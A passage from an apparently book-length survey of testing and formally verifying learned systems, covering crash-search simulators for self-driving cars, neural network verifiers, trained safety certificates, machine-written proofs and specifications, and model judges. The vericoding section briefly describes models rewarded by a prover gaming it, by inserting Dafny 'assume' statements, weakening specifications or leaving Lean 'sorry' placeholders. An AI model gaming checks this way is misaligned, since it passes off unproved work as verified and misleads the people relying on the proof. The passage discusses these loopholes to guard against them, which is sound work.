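Suppose another driver makes a dangerous cut-in once in a million miles, and the tested car crashes in one of every ten cut-ins. A tester would have to simulate a billion ordinary miles to see about 100 crashes. If the simulator makes cut-ins 10,000 times as common, 100,000 miles are enough to see that many. The tester then counts each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash, so the estimate is still one crash per ten million miles.

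In real traffic, several drivers make decisions at every moment, and it is hard to know which decisions to make riskier. Shuo Feng, Haowei Sun and colleagues trained a network to make this choice in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. Their method removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones. They report that it made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. They also tested a real car on tracks while a computer added simulated traffic around it.

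This is the most impressive of the learned searches because it gives a crash rate as well as a list of crashes. But the rate is only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic, which people built from recorded driving. If real drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as those in the model, the estimated rate of these crashes will be ten times too low. An event with zero probability in the model never occurs in the simulation, however fast the search is, so a model without pedestrians between crosswalks could not have produced the crash in Tempe.

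### Generated worlds and generated scenarios

In 2025 and 2026, developers began to replace hand-built simulators with learned ones. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in March 2025, generates video for several cameras at once. Users can set the weather, the road layout, the positions of other road users and the car's movements. In February 2026, Waymo presented a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's model generates both images and laser-scanner data, and it accepts text instructions.

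These tools could save a great deal of work. To build a digital copy of one part of a test site for the right-turn scenario, engineers collected hundreds of gigabytes of sensor data, processed tens of thousands of images, and then marked the lanes, signs and crosswalks. But a learned simulator's pictures are open to the same doubt as those from the generator for the taxiing aircraft. The doubt is greatest for rare events, which appear least often in the training data and which testers most want to simulate.

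Language models can write the scenarios. *ScenicNL* (2024) uses them to turn crash reports into Scenic programs. *From Words to Collisions* (2025), by Yuan Gao, Mattia Piccinini and colleagues, uses them to assess how dangerous a scenario is and then change another vehicle's path to make it more dangerous. Crash reports are a promising source because they include situations that a team might not think of, such as a pedestrian between crosswalks, but they only cover situations that have already led to a crash.

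People have to check whether the generated scenario is the one they wanted. If an engineer wants a cut-in from the right and a language model writes one from the left, a monitor like RoadLogic's will still confirm that every run matches the generated scenario.

### Crashes that happen only in the simulator

All these searches rely on the simulator being accurate, so they also find crashes caused by its errors. If a programming mistake lets a simulated car jump half a metre sideways in an instant, a search for crashes will soon use the jump because it causes them easily. An engineer who watches the run will notice this, but a subtler error can go unnoticed for much longer. For example, if the simulated tyres have too little grip in rain, the search will report many plausible crashes in rain and spend less time on the driving system's real weaknesses.

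The best check is to repeat some of the tests with a real car. Fremont and colleagues took seven of their simulated cases to a test track, with a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform and a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. Eight people needed half a day just to set up. Over 23 runs, the results were as follows:

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Broke the 2.5-metre rule on the track |
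|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

One of the five violations was a collision with the dummy. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing which tests to run, but eight runs are too few to estimate precisely what share of the simulated failures would also occur in reality. The true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

The distances matched less well than the verdicts. In one case that the simulator rated safe, the car's smallest distance from the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. The many possible reasons include errors in the car's starting position, differences in what its sensors detected, and the timing of the dummy, which the researchers had to start by hand after a countdown. When they fed the values recorded on the track back into the simulator, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did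 not model a slight slope correctly.

The recordings also suggested why the car had failed. In the collision, Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five violations, its planning software switched between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first. A simulator that gave Apollo the exact position of every pedestrian could have revealed the planning fault, but not the failure to detect the dummy.

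Repeating simulated failures on a track reveals which ones occur only in simulation. It misses dangerous cases that the simulator shows as safe, because a search for failures discards them. Fremont and colleagues found one such case because they also tested cases on the track that had been safe in simulation. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in the simulator, but in one of the three track runs the pedestrian was only 1.94 metres from the car's centre at the closest point.

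## Machine learning that does the proving

A learned search for crashes is limited by the accuracy of its simulator, which nobody can check completely, but in proof a program can often check a learned suggestion exactly. For example, a trained network might suggest the slopes α for a verifier's linear bounds. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bounds' validity doesn't depend on how the network was trained or how often it errs, although a poor suggestion may make the verifier return "unknown".

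In most safe uses of machine learning in proof, a learned system proposes something that is hard to find, and a small, trusted program checks it. A bad proposal wastes time, but it can't turn a false property into a proved one. This holds only if the checker is correct and the learned system can't change the claim before the check.

### Choosing which neuron to split

Branch and bound suits this pattern well, because the verifier can split on any undecided neuron without making the proof wrong. Suppose a larger network contains the two-neuron network plus ten neurons that have no effect on y. If a poor rule splits on those ten first, and every combination of their signs is possible, the verifier must repeat the three-branch proof of y ≤ 2.5 in 1,024 branches. The proof is still correct but takes about a thousand times as long.

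A verifier can choose a good split by trying every candidate, computing the bounds for both halves and keeping the best, but with thousands of neurons this takes too long to do at every step. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) trains a second network to imitate these choices. The second network takes the network being verified as input, in the form of a graph of connected neurons, and predicts which split would help most. The paper reports that this roughly halved both the number of branches and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule at the time.

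Hand-designed rules have improved since then. Shi and colleagues use a shortcut to estimate the bound each split would give, carrying the limits straight back to the inputs instead of layer by layer. Their rule needs no training and is quick to compute, whereas a learned rule helps only if it saves more time than it takes to run.

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, study the case where a user has many properties to prove about one network, as in Kaulen's trial with 10,000 test pictures per classifier. Training is more likely to be worthwhile in this case. They train a second network to predict how well the search will go after each possible split. They use reinforcement learning, starting from recorded examples of good decisions and then improving by trial and error. They report that this substantially reduces the average time and the number of steps compared with modern splitting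 rules.

NeuralSAT's developers are also working on this. *Verifying neural networks with reinforcement learning*, by Duong, Thanh and Nguyen, has been accepted at NeurIPS 2026, and Ladner and colleagues list it among the tool's publications. But the developers' descriptions of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition don't mention a trained splitting rule, so the competition results can't yet be used to judge learned splitting.

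Methods based on ordinary logic still compete well with machine learning. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) uses no machine learning. "Learning" in the title is meant in an older sense, in which a solver records facts it has deduced. The method tries each undecided neuron as on and then as off, and quickly recomputes the bounds each time. If one setting is impossible, the neuron must have the other. If a setting forces another neuron on or off, the method records that too. For example, a neuron with the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 can be on only if the neuron with the sum x₁ + x₂ is also on.

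Recorded implications between neurons make cuts stronger. Suppose a verifier has recorded that whenever one neuron is on, a second is too, and has ruled out the combination in which both are on and a third is off. It can drop the second neuron from that combination, because the first implies it, and excluding the shorter combination rules out more branches. Davis and Wu added the method to α,β-CROWN and to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and proved up to 34% more properties. They also proved that the recorded implications are correct as long as the bounds are.

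### Training a certificate

Machine learning can also propose the central idea of a proof, such as a certificate function for a controller. Following the controller's states step by step works for a few seconds, but the over-estimates build up. A certificate function assigns a number to every state, and a proof about how that number changes in one step covers any length of time.

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step:

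V(next state) < V(state).

A barrier function shows that a system stays safe. It is at most zero in every permitted starting state and positive in every unsafe state. If it is at most zero in one state, it must also be at most zero in the next, so a system that starts in a permitted state can never reach an unsafe one.

Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane and drifts sideways by w metres per step. After each step, its distance is x/2 + w and its drift is w/2. A simple candidate for V is

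V = |x| + b·|w|,

where training has to find the weight b. This V is a tiny ReLU network, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The training program samples states, calculates V before and after one step, and adjusts b wherever V fails to fall.

If every sampled state has a drift smaller than its distance from the centre, b = 1 appears to work, because V falls at every sample. A verifier checks all the states and finds a counterexample at x = 0 and w = 1, where V rises from 1 to 1.5. The training program adds this state to the samples and raises b. Any value above 2 works. With b = 3, the next value of V is at most |x|/2 + 2.5|w|, which is below the current value except at the target, so the proof succeeds.

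If the lane ends 3 metres from the centre, the same function also gives a barrier, B = V − 3, which is positive wherever the car is outside the lane. Since V never rises, a car that starts with V at most 3 never leaves the lane.

Cersyve, one of the competition's benchmarks, consists of trained safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Its developers joined each certificate to the controller and the equations of motion so that a verifier can treat the whole calculation as one network. The property requires that every state the certificate marks as safe meets the safety rule and leads to a next state that is also marked as safe. This must hold over the whole range of states, whereas most benchmarks only cover inputs close to known examples. The developers' training tools use verification results to improve a certificate, much like the loop in the car example.

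The winner settled all 12 cersyve problems, each within a limit of less than two minutes, helped by the small number of inputs.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that moves in two dimensions. It has one network with six inputs and 275 parameters. Each of its 80 problems covers a ring of states in which V lies between two limits, which leaves out the target, where V can't fall any further. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This removed the sines and cosines, which are difficult for verifiers. But a proof then applies to the approximation, and someone still has to show that the real drone moves in nearly the same way.

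The difference can matter. If the car's drift shrank by only a tenth at each step, instead of by half, V with b = 3 would rise from 3 to 3.7 in one step from x = 0 and w = 1. The certificate would be wrong even though the car would still settle in its lane, and proving that it settles would require a b above 10. So a failed certificate doesn't show that a controller is unsafe.

### Floyd's shrinking quantity, found by training

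*Neural Model Checking* (2024) applies this approach to chips, where the system is ordinary digital logic and only the certificate is a neural network. The properties concern whole runs of the chip, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A run breaks this property if some request never gets an answer. The method builds a small machine, an automaton, that passes through a marked state infinitely often during any such run. It then trains a network to calculate a ranking function, which must fall every time the automaton reaches a marked state and never rise in between. Because the function can't fall forever, no run can break the property if these conditions hold.

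This is Floyd's argument for proving that a program finishes. In a chip that starts a counter at 5 when a request arrives and answers when it reaches 0, the counter would serve as the ranking function. An engineer could see that immediately, but in real designs the ranking function may have to be a complicated combination of many signals, and training is one way to search for it.

After training, the program stores the network's weights with limited precision so that a logic solver can calculate with them exactly. The solver then looks for any single step that breaks the rule. If it finds none, the property holds for runs of any length. *Neural Model Checking* reports that the method outperformed two academic and two commercial model checkers on 194 standard hardware problems. The method works well because the solver only has to check a ranking function, which is much easier than finding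 one.

### A verifier written by a language model

Vibecheck came second in the 2026 verifier competition, less than 3% behind the winner, α,β-CROWN, and had no recorded incorrect results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
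|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 |

Wehbe and Bak, with Eli Pregerson, also entered nnenum, a tool that Bak first published years earlier. It finished eleventh with 489.3 points. Two months of work with a language model produced a far more competitive tool than years of occasional work on nnenum. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nnenum runs without a graphics processor and they entered it in only about half of the benchmarks.

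Claude's code relied on a great deal of earlier human work. According to the developers' description, vibecheck uses Gurobi and combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes, all techniques that researchers had already published. The VNN-LIB format defined what each problem meant, years of public benchmarks provided problems to practise on, and the scoring rules set a clear target. Bak also knew the subject unusually well, having helped to organise the competition and propose some of its benchmarks.

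Wehbe and Bak describe the tool's branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". If it is new, Claude contributed more than a good implementation of other people's methods, but someone would need to compare it carefully with earlier solvers to establish that.

The clean score is harder to interpret. The organisers ran the network on each counterexample, so vibecheck fits the safe pattern there, and a bug in Claude's code could not have made an invalid counterexample pass. The 1,947 proofs don't fit that pattern, because the learned system wrote the program that does the checking. A false proof goes undetected unless some tool finds a counterexample.

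Suppose a bug made the verifier treat a neuron as always on when its sum could lie between −0.001 and 2. Ignoring such a small range of negative values would almost never change a verdict. A competition with a few thousand problems might never expose the mistake, but a user with millions of problems could run into it, and an attacker looking for such errors could find it. Most of the benchmarks were also public while Wehbe and Bak were developing the tool, so any remaining bugs are more likely to affect other kinds of problem.

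Vibecheck's agreement with other verifiers is some reassurance, but less than if the tools were independent. Vibecheck uses the same published methods as those verifiers, and Claude may have seen their public code in training. A mistake in one of those sources could therefore appear in several tools.

Problems with known answers make a better test. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, and the organisers plan to explore using such answers in future scoring. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, constructed problems whose answers follow from mathematics. They found several faults in how widely used verifiers handle small numerical differences, as well as a programming bug. People wrote most verifiers, so these faults don't count against Claude in particular.

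The more lasting remedy is to have the verifier produce a certificate for each proof that a small program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote such a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved it sound (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). If vibecheck produced certificates for this checker, users could rely on vibecheck's proofs without trusting Claude's code. The same would be true of α,β-CROWN and its code.

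### Code that arrives with its proof

Language models can also write ordinary programs together with proofs that they meet a given specification. This is called vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a user describes a program in English and accepts whatever seems to work. For the egg program, a person would supply Hoare's two conditions and the requirement that a box hold at least one egg. The model would generate the loop, along with the claims that x = r + y·q holds after every pass and that r shrinks. A prover would check each claim. If one failed, the model could use the error message to try again.

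*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny was designed for proving programs correct, and its prover fills in many of the steps automatically. Verus is a similar tool for Rust programs. Lean is a proof assistant, and its users usually have to write much more of the proof themselves. The tasks also differ between the languages, so the percentages don't only reflect how hard each language is.

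The differences between models were large too. On 4,006 of the Lean tasks, GPT-5 solved 38.0% and the next best model 12.7%. In a separate comparison, adding an English description to the formal specification generally didn't help, apparently because a precise specification already contains most of what a model needs. With the description, GPT-5's success rate in Dafny fell from 76.4% to 68.8%, and the share of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved barely changed, from 87.3% to 86.6%.

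The task is easier when the program already exists. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes DafnyBench as a set of 782 tasks in which a model only has to add the statements that the prover needs to finish a proof. In 2025, Claude Opus succeeded on 89.2% of the tasks, and at least one model succeeded on 96.8%. By 2026, Claude Code could solve nearly all of CLEVER, a set of tasks in Lean, when given the error messages.

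A prover's verdict can also serve as the reward in training, providing unlimited feedback without anyone marking the answers. But a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to exploit loopholes in it, as a search for crashes exploits errors in a simulator. Dafny, for example, lets a programmer write "assume" before a claim, and the prover accepts the claim without proof. A benchmark that didn't forbid this would reward models for assuming what they should have proved. The checking program must also make sure that the model hasn't weakened the specification.

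Projects in 2026 were much larger than these exercises. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised a programming agent but wrote none of the code himself. The agent produced 77,700 lines of code, including encryption and a secure messaging program, in Ada/SPARK, a language for safety-critical software. The prover confirmed 49,280 claims about this code. Supervising the agent cost roughly a twentieth to a fortieth as much as verification by hand.

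The proofs still missed several critical defects. A prover checks only the properties written in the code's annotations. For example, it might show that an encryption routine never reads outside its own memory, yet accept the routine even if it uses the wrong key. The agent had made proofs much easier to produce, but they covered only some of the ways security software can fail.

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports an even larger effort, in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, which is what a computer runs, so a compiler's mistake in translating the source code could not invalidate them. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in the result, but outsiders can recheck proofs by machine.

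The proofs total 180 million lines, an average of about 1.5 million per library, so people have to rely on the program that checks them. A person still needs to read the properties the proofs establish, which are much shorter, and decide whether they are the right ones.

### Why proved code is not a proved network

None of this shows that a language model could prove much about a large neural network. When a language model writes ordinary code, it can choose a structure that makes the proof easier, include a useful statement at every loop, and rewrite the program if a proof fails. A trained network is already built and has no such statements, and rewriting it to make the proof easier may change its answers.

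The proofs also concern different claims. Verifying a library could show that a car's computer multiplies the network's weights and inputs correctly, but the network could still miss a pedestrian if its weights were badly chosen.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes to avoid the problem of verifying the most powerful neural networks by not deploying them. People would instead use them to discover algorithms and knowledge, then have them express what they had learned as ordinary software with proofs. He points out that people can write down part of what they know as a program, while cats can't, and conjectures that more intelligent networks can express a larger share of their knowledge this way.

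This would be very attractive where people can state what the software must do. A flight controller extracted from a network could come with a proof that it keeps an aircraft within given limits, and it would fly the aircraft in place of the network. But the conjecture is untested for tasks such as vision. Thrun's robot arm gives some reason for doubt, because even 10,000 extracted rules left gaps. A program extracted from a pedestrian detector might be as large and as hard to follow as the detector itself. A prover could show that the program never divides by zero or runs out of memory, but proving that it detects pedestrians would still require a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

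## Whether machine learning can write the requirements and judge the results

A small program can check a proof that a learned system wrote, because people fixed the requirement beforehand. If the learned system also writes the requirement, or decides whether a test run passed, people lose this protection. A proof checker can't determine whether a requirement describes what people want.

### Grading an overtake

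Hollander's example of one car overtaking another shows why engineers might still use machine learning to write requirements and judge results. Overtakes and undue risk are easier to recognise in a recording than to define, which is a reason to train a network on labelled examples.

Driving rules also have exceptions, and Hollander notes in his 2017 post for Foretellix that even a collision is not always a fault. Suppose a car has a 60% chance of crashing if it stays in its lane and a 10% chance if it swerves. Swerving is right, but about ten of 100 simulations of it will end in a crash, and each one will count as a failure under the rule "do not collide".

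Hollander therefore imagined replacing the rules with a learned "total-cost checker", which would test whether the car minimizes the expected cost of accidents, delays and so on. People would write only the cost formula. Suppose the formula counts a minute's delay as 1 and a crash as 100,000. An overtake that saves two minutes is then worthwhile if it adds less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of a crash. If a crash counts as 1,000,000, the limit is 1 in 500,000. Recordings might show which figure drivers act on, but not which figure is acceptable.

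He thought regulators would find it absurd to rely on such a checker alone, and would want to see which scenarios and parameter values the manufacturer had tested, which checks it had run, and how it had looked for unexpected bugs. He concluded that people would keep writing the scenarios, coverage goals and checks, while machine learning did more of the surrounding work.

### Do the rules have to come from people?

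Institutions may not always demand human-written rules. Regulators approve some medicines based on trials even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work, so they might also accept a learned checker with a good record. But people decide in advance what a trial measures. Written requirements are also useful after an accident. After the Tempe crash, investigators could identify a missing requirement about people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber could add it. If a learned checker had passed the car, its good score would have given them little indication of what to correct.

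A separate claim, which doesn't depend on what regulators want, is that a learned checker can't be used to establish its own accuracy. If a checker passes 98% of overtakes, people learn little about the driving until they know how often the checker is right. To find out, they have to compare its grades with grades from another source. If that source is a second learned checker, its accuracy has to be checked too. The comparisons can stop only at something people accept for other reasons, such as an expert's judgement or a measurement showing that two cars touched.

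Labelled data can provide this outside standard without any written rule. If experts grade 5,000 overtakes, their grades serve as the requirement. This is a good objection to the claim that people must write rules, but people still supply the standard. They assign the labels, choose the recordings and set the threshold at which a grade counts as a failure.

The threshold affects both how many bad overtakes the checker misses and how many good ones it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 overtakes are bad. At a low threshold, the checker might catch 95 of them but also flag 297 good ones, so three quarters of its alarms would be false. At a higher threshold, it might catch only 70 and flag 20 good ones. Somebody has to decide how many bad overtakes the checker may miss so that engineers have fewer false alarms to review.

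Another objection is that human rules are incomplete, and a learned checker may detect problems that nobody wrote down. A network trained on many graded drives might flag a car that lingers beside a lorry for a minute, even if no rule mentions it. This is probably the best reason to use a learned checker. But the checker may fail in the same situations as the driving system. If 60 of the 100 bad overtakes involve motorcycles, and both systems were trained on data with hardly any motorcycles, the checker might catch 38 of the other 40 and none of the 60. The test report would show 38 faults, with no indication that 62 were missed. Training the checker on different data reduces this risk. A rule about measured distance also helps, because it applies to motorcycles as well as cars, provided the sensors detect them.

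### From sentences to temporal logic

Language models can also help by turning requirements that people state in ordinary words into specifications. For requirements about time, the specification is often a formula in linear temporal logic, which has symbols for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

For *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), Ma, Wen and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o alone translated only 49 into correct formulas, although it identified 98.5% of the basic facts in them. It mostly failed at combining these facts. For example, one requirement allowed a navigation system some time to choose among four outputs, but GPT-4o left out "eventually", so its formula required the output immediately. The researchers call such mistakes silent failures because the formula is valid but has the wrong meaning.

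The tool Req2LTL gives the model a smaller task. The model breaks the sentence into a tree that shows when the requirement applies, how its parts are related, and which basic facts it contains. An ordinary program checks the tree's structure and converts it into a formula by fixed rules. Engineers can also inspect the tree as a diagram. This approach raised the accuracy to 88.4%.

One of their reference answers shows how hard it can be to determine the correct translation. The requirement says that a system using two navigation modules must average their angles, unless it switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o's formula requires the average whenever both modules are in use and neither exception applies. The reference formula requires the average until one of the exceptions occurs. But in standard temporal logic, "a until b" also requires b to happen eventually, whereas the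 English sentence doesn't require either exception to occur. If neither ever did, a system that always averaged correctly would satisfy GPT-4o's formula but violate the reference.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six newer models five attempts at translating each of 15 requirements and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the requirement was violated.

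The models did worst on a requirement that allowed manual override except under two special conditions, getting only 17% of attempts right. In a typical formula, the "if" part was that an automatic mode is selected and neither condition holds, and the "then" part was that override is permitted. An if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so under either special condition this formula allows anything, including the override it was supposed to forbid.

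Newcomb and Ochoa suggest a tool that draws formulas as timelines, and had the models explain each formula in words, so that engineers who don't know temporal logic can check the formulas. They still advise people to inspect if-then formulas with special care.

### Contracts for programs

An ordinary program's specification usually has a precondition, which defines which inputs are allowed, and a postcondition, which defines which outputs are correct. Together they form a contract, and either part can be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing.

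| Mistake | What the contract says | Case that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each number is larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Precondition too loose | The list has the stated length | Accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 |
| Postcondition too strict | The result is a position that holds the number | Rejects −1 when 24 is missing |
| Postcondition too loose | Any position that holds the number will do | Accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at 1 |

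A precondition that is too strict and a postcondition that is too loose are the dangerous mistakes, because a faulty program can then pass. The opposite mistakes tend to make a correct program fail, so somebody will probably notice them.

Agarwal and colleagues asked language models to write contracts for 581 problems from programming contests. They ran each contract on the official tests and on inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a contract that passed for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51.1 to 57.8%. Models often failed on problems for which they could already write a correct program. The contestants' inputs exposed errors that the official tests missed.

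Training can improve these results considerably. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models write each postcondition both as a logical statement and in a form that a computer can run on test cases. They used the test results as part of the reward in training. This raised the first-attempt success rate of a model with 27 billion parameters from 4.5% to 65.7%, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5. To discourage shortcuts, the researchers gave no reward for code with the test answers copied into it, and little for a postcondition that only restated an algorithm.

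A prover can confirm that the two forms agree, but both may contain the same misunderstanding. Expert review found nine such errors in 300 problems. Reviewers confirmed 90 of a separate sample of 100 model-written contracts that had passed all the automatic checks. The errors in the other ten were all in the definition of a valid input.

### Specifications that are too easy to satisfy

A system can satisfy a requirement for a reason that makes the result worthless. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives the standard example. "Every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds if nobody makes a request. A car that never overtakes satisfies "after every overtake, the car returns to its lane within ten seconds". Engineers say such requirements hold vacuously.

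A program can check for this by replacing part of the requirement with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part makes no difference. For the car that never overtakes, the requirement would still hold if "returns to its lane" were replaced by something impossible. *LASA* (2025) describes this test in connection with security properties that language models write for chips. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now run such checks as a standard step.

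Contracts written by language models need the same scrutiny. *Re:Form* (2025) shows one that required only that −1.111 equal −1.111, which any program satisfies. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,081 files in which a verifier had accepted a program together with its model-written contract and proof. They showed that 104 of the contracts either ruled out every input or allowed every output.

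Incomplete contracts were much more common. One program had to return the shortest list in a collection. Its contract required the right length but didn't require the result to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract would have accepted [9]. A vacuity check doesn't find this mistake, because the contract rules out some outputs.

Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three of the study's checks, which looked for vacuity, tried test cases and compared the contract with a reference. The others aren't all wrong, since many were flagged only because an attempt to prove them equivalent to the reference failed, which can happen even if the contracts agree on every allowed input. About 24% had stronger evidence against them, usually a concrete case that the contract got wrong. Most of the contracts came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, so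 current models would probably do better.

The reference contracts had faults too. Reviewers examined 61 that looked suspicious and judged 36 probably defective. After the researchers repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed the comparison with it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

### Stating the right theorem

The task is harder if nobody tells the model what the program is for. In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) gave agents a Python file with a short description, code and tests. The agents had to rewrite the program in the proof assistant Lean, decide which theorems to state about it, and prove them. The benchmark has 884 tasks, but the main results cover a core of 176 reference files.

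Lean accepted every file from OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, and from Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, but this is weak evidence because Lean also accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof. On average, Codex proved 24% of the theorems it stated in each file and Claude Code 11%. Their theorems scored only about 0.10 out of 1 for how well they matched those of human curators. Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the theorems is at least as serious a bottleneck as proving them. On *VERINA*, an earlier benchmark, proving was much harder than writing specifications. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of the tasks but found proofs for only about 5%.

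The score of 0.10 is a rough estimate. Sonnet 4.6 judged how well the theorems matched, including those it had written itself as Claude Code. The researchers compared a different judge model with human raters and found a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.38 when they compared only the rankings. The curators could also have chosen other theorems. For a sorting program, an agent might prove that the output is in order, while the curator wanted a proof that no item disappears. The agent would score badly even though both theorems are useful.

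Even so, the result suggests that requirements derived from code alone, like properties mined from a network, may simply record existing mistakes. Some researchers already distrust machine-written specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) excludes six groups of benchmark tasks from its experiments, partly because models had translated the tasks' specifications from informal documentation or code.

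### Language models as judges

Developers who lack good tests often use another language model to judge the result. Agarwal and colleagues found that such a judge missed 26% of the faulty contracts that test cases exposed. In *VerusEval*, a judge that compared each accepted contract with its program gave an average score of 0.93 out of 1, but the verifier could prove only 46.8% of these contracts equivalent to their references. The judge had to infer each program's purpose from the program itself. When a judge was given the reference contract instead, the average score fell to 0.78.

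Model judges can also catch problems that tests miss. In *AuXSpec*, a model judge rejected 19.6% of the programs that had passed all their tests, because they might never finish or would be too slow on large inputs. But later proof attempts exposed errors that both the judges and the tests had missed in 31 of 3,037 problem files.

All these judges assess code and contracts, where tests and proofs can reveal their mistakes. A model that grades recorded overtakes has to be checked mainly against people's grades of the same recordings. Such a model could reasonably choose which runs engineers watch first, while fixed rules check for collisions and minimum distances. People should also grade a random sample of the runs it passed, to estimate how many bad ones it missed. As with the pedestrian pictures, finding no bad runs in a sample of 300 would suggest that fewer than 1% of the passed runs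 are bad.

### Readable rules from examples

Program induction learns from examples but produces a rule people can read. It searches for a short program, built from terms people have chosen, that reproduces a set of observations. Foretellix's *Using program induction for verification*, another post from 2017, describes a method by Svetlin Penkov and Subramanian Ramamoorthy. From recordings of a network playing the video game Pong, the method produced a formula for the next move based on the heights of the ball and the paddle. From observations of a person stacking cubes, it produced steps such as "pick cube 5, place above cube 4", although the program itself contained only a numerical value that people interpreted as "above".

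For overtaking, people would label videos as good, too timid or bad, and the method would propose rules that separate the three groups. It might propose that an overtake is bad if the car returns to its lane less than 3 seconds before an oncoming car passes. An engineer can see that this rule ignores wet roads and correct it, but the same gap would be much harder to find in a neural checker.

Hollander also hoped the method could describe exceptions. Suppose most recordings of a traffic circle fit the rule "wait if a car in the circle is close, otherwise go", but a few don't. A good method might add that everyone gives way to a police car with its siren on. It could write this rule only if people had given it a term for sirens.

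In 2017, Foretellix did not consider the technique ready for use. One problem is that a program learned from recordings can't distinguish "never" from "very rarely". If none of 10,000 recorded overtakes crosses a solid line, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. Testers need to know which it is, because they look for bugs by making rare events common.

### Turning unexplained runs into rules

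Hollander's mixed procedure begins with one clear rule, that a car must not hit the car it is overtaking except in very unusual cases. Everything else is a grey area. Engineers run many random overtakes, and machine learning finds recurring situations in them. People then write rules for these situations, which shrinks the grey area, and the process repeats.

Suppose 10,000 simulated overtakes include 12 collisions, which engineers examine one by one. Among the other 9,988 runs, a clustering program finds 400 in which the car pulls out and then drops back. An engineer watches 20 of these. In most of them an oncoming car appeared, but in a few the car had no visible reason to drop back. She writes a rule that dropping back is acceptable if an oncoming car was less than a certain number of seconds away, and otherwise counts as too timid. The rule can then be used to grade all 400 runs. The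 group also becomes a new scenario, in which the test generator can vary when the oncoming car appears and its speed.

This partly answers the objection that human rules are incomplete, because the groups can reveal situations nobody had listed. But a situation the simulator never produces won't appear in any group. A fault that occurs only once may also end up in a large group of harmless runs, where the engineer is unlikely to notice it.

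### The work that remains

Machine learning can already do much of the work of drafting requirements and sorting results. A model can write the first version of a formula or contract, a program can check it for vacuity, and clustering can sort thousands of runs into a few dozen groups. The error rates measured so far are high enough that a person still has to review each draft before using it in a safety argument.

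A program can help people who don't read formal logic review a requirement by comparing two drafts and finding a case on which they disagree. The reviewer then decides which verdict is right. For example, anyone who knows the task can say whether [9] is an acceptable answer when the collection contains only [1, 2] and [3]. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that both drafts share, so reviewers also need to think of cases themselves.

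People also have to decide how heavily to weigh a crash against a delay, when driving is too timid, and which road users the training and test data must include. Recordings of how people drive now can inform these decisions, but they contain plenty of driving that nobody would want a car to copy.

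## Certifying learned systems in aviation

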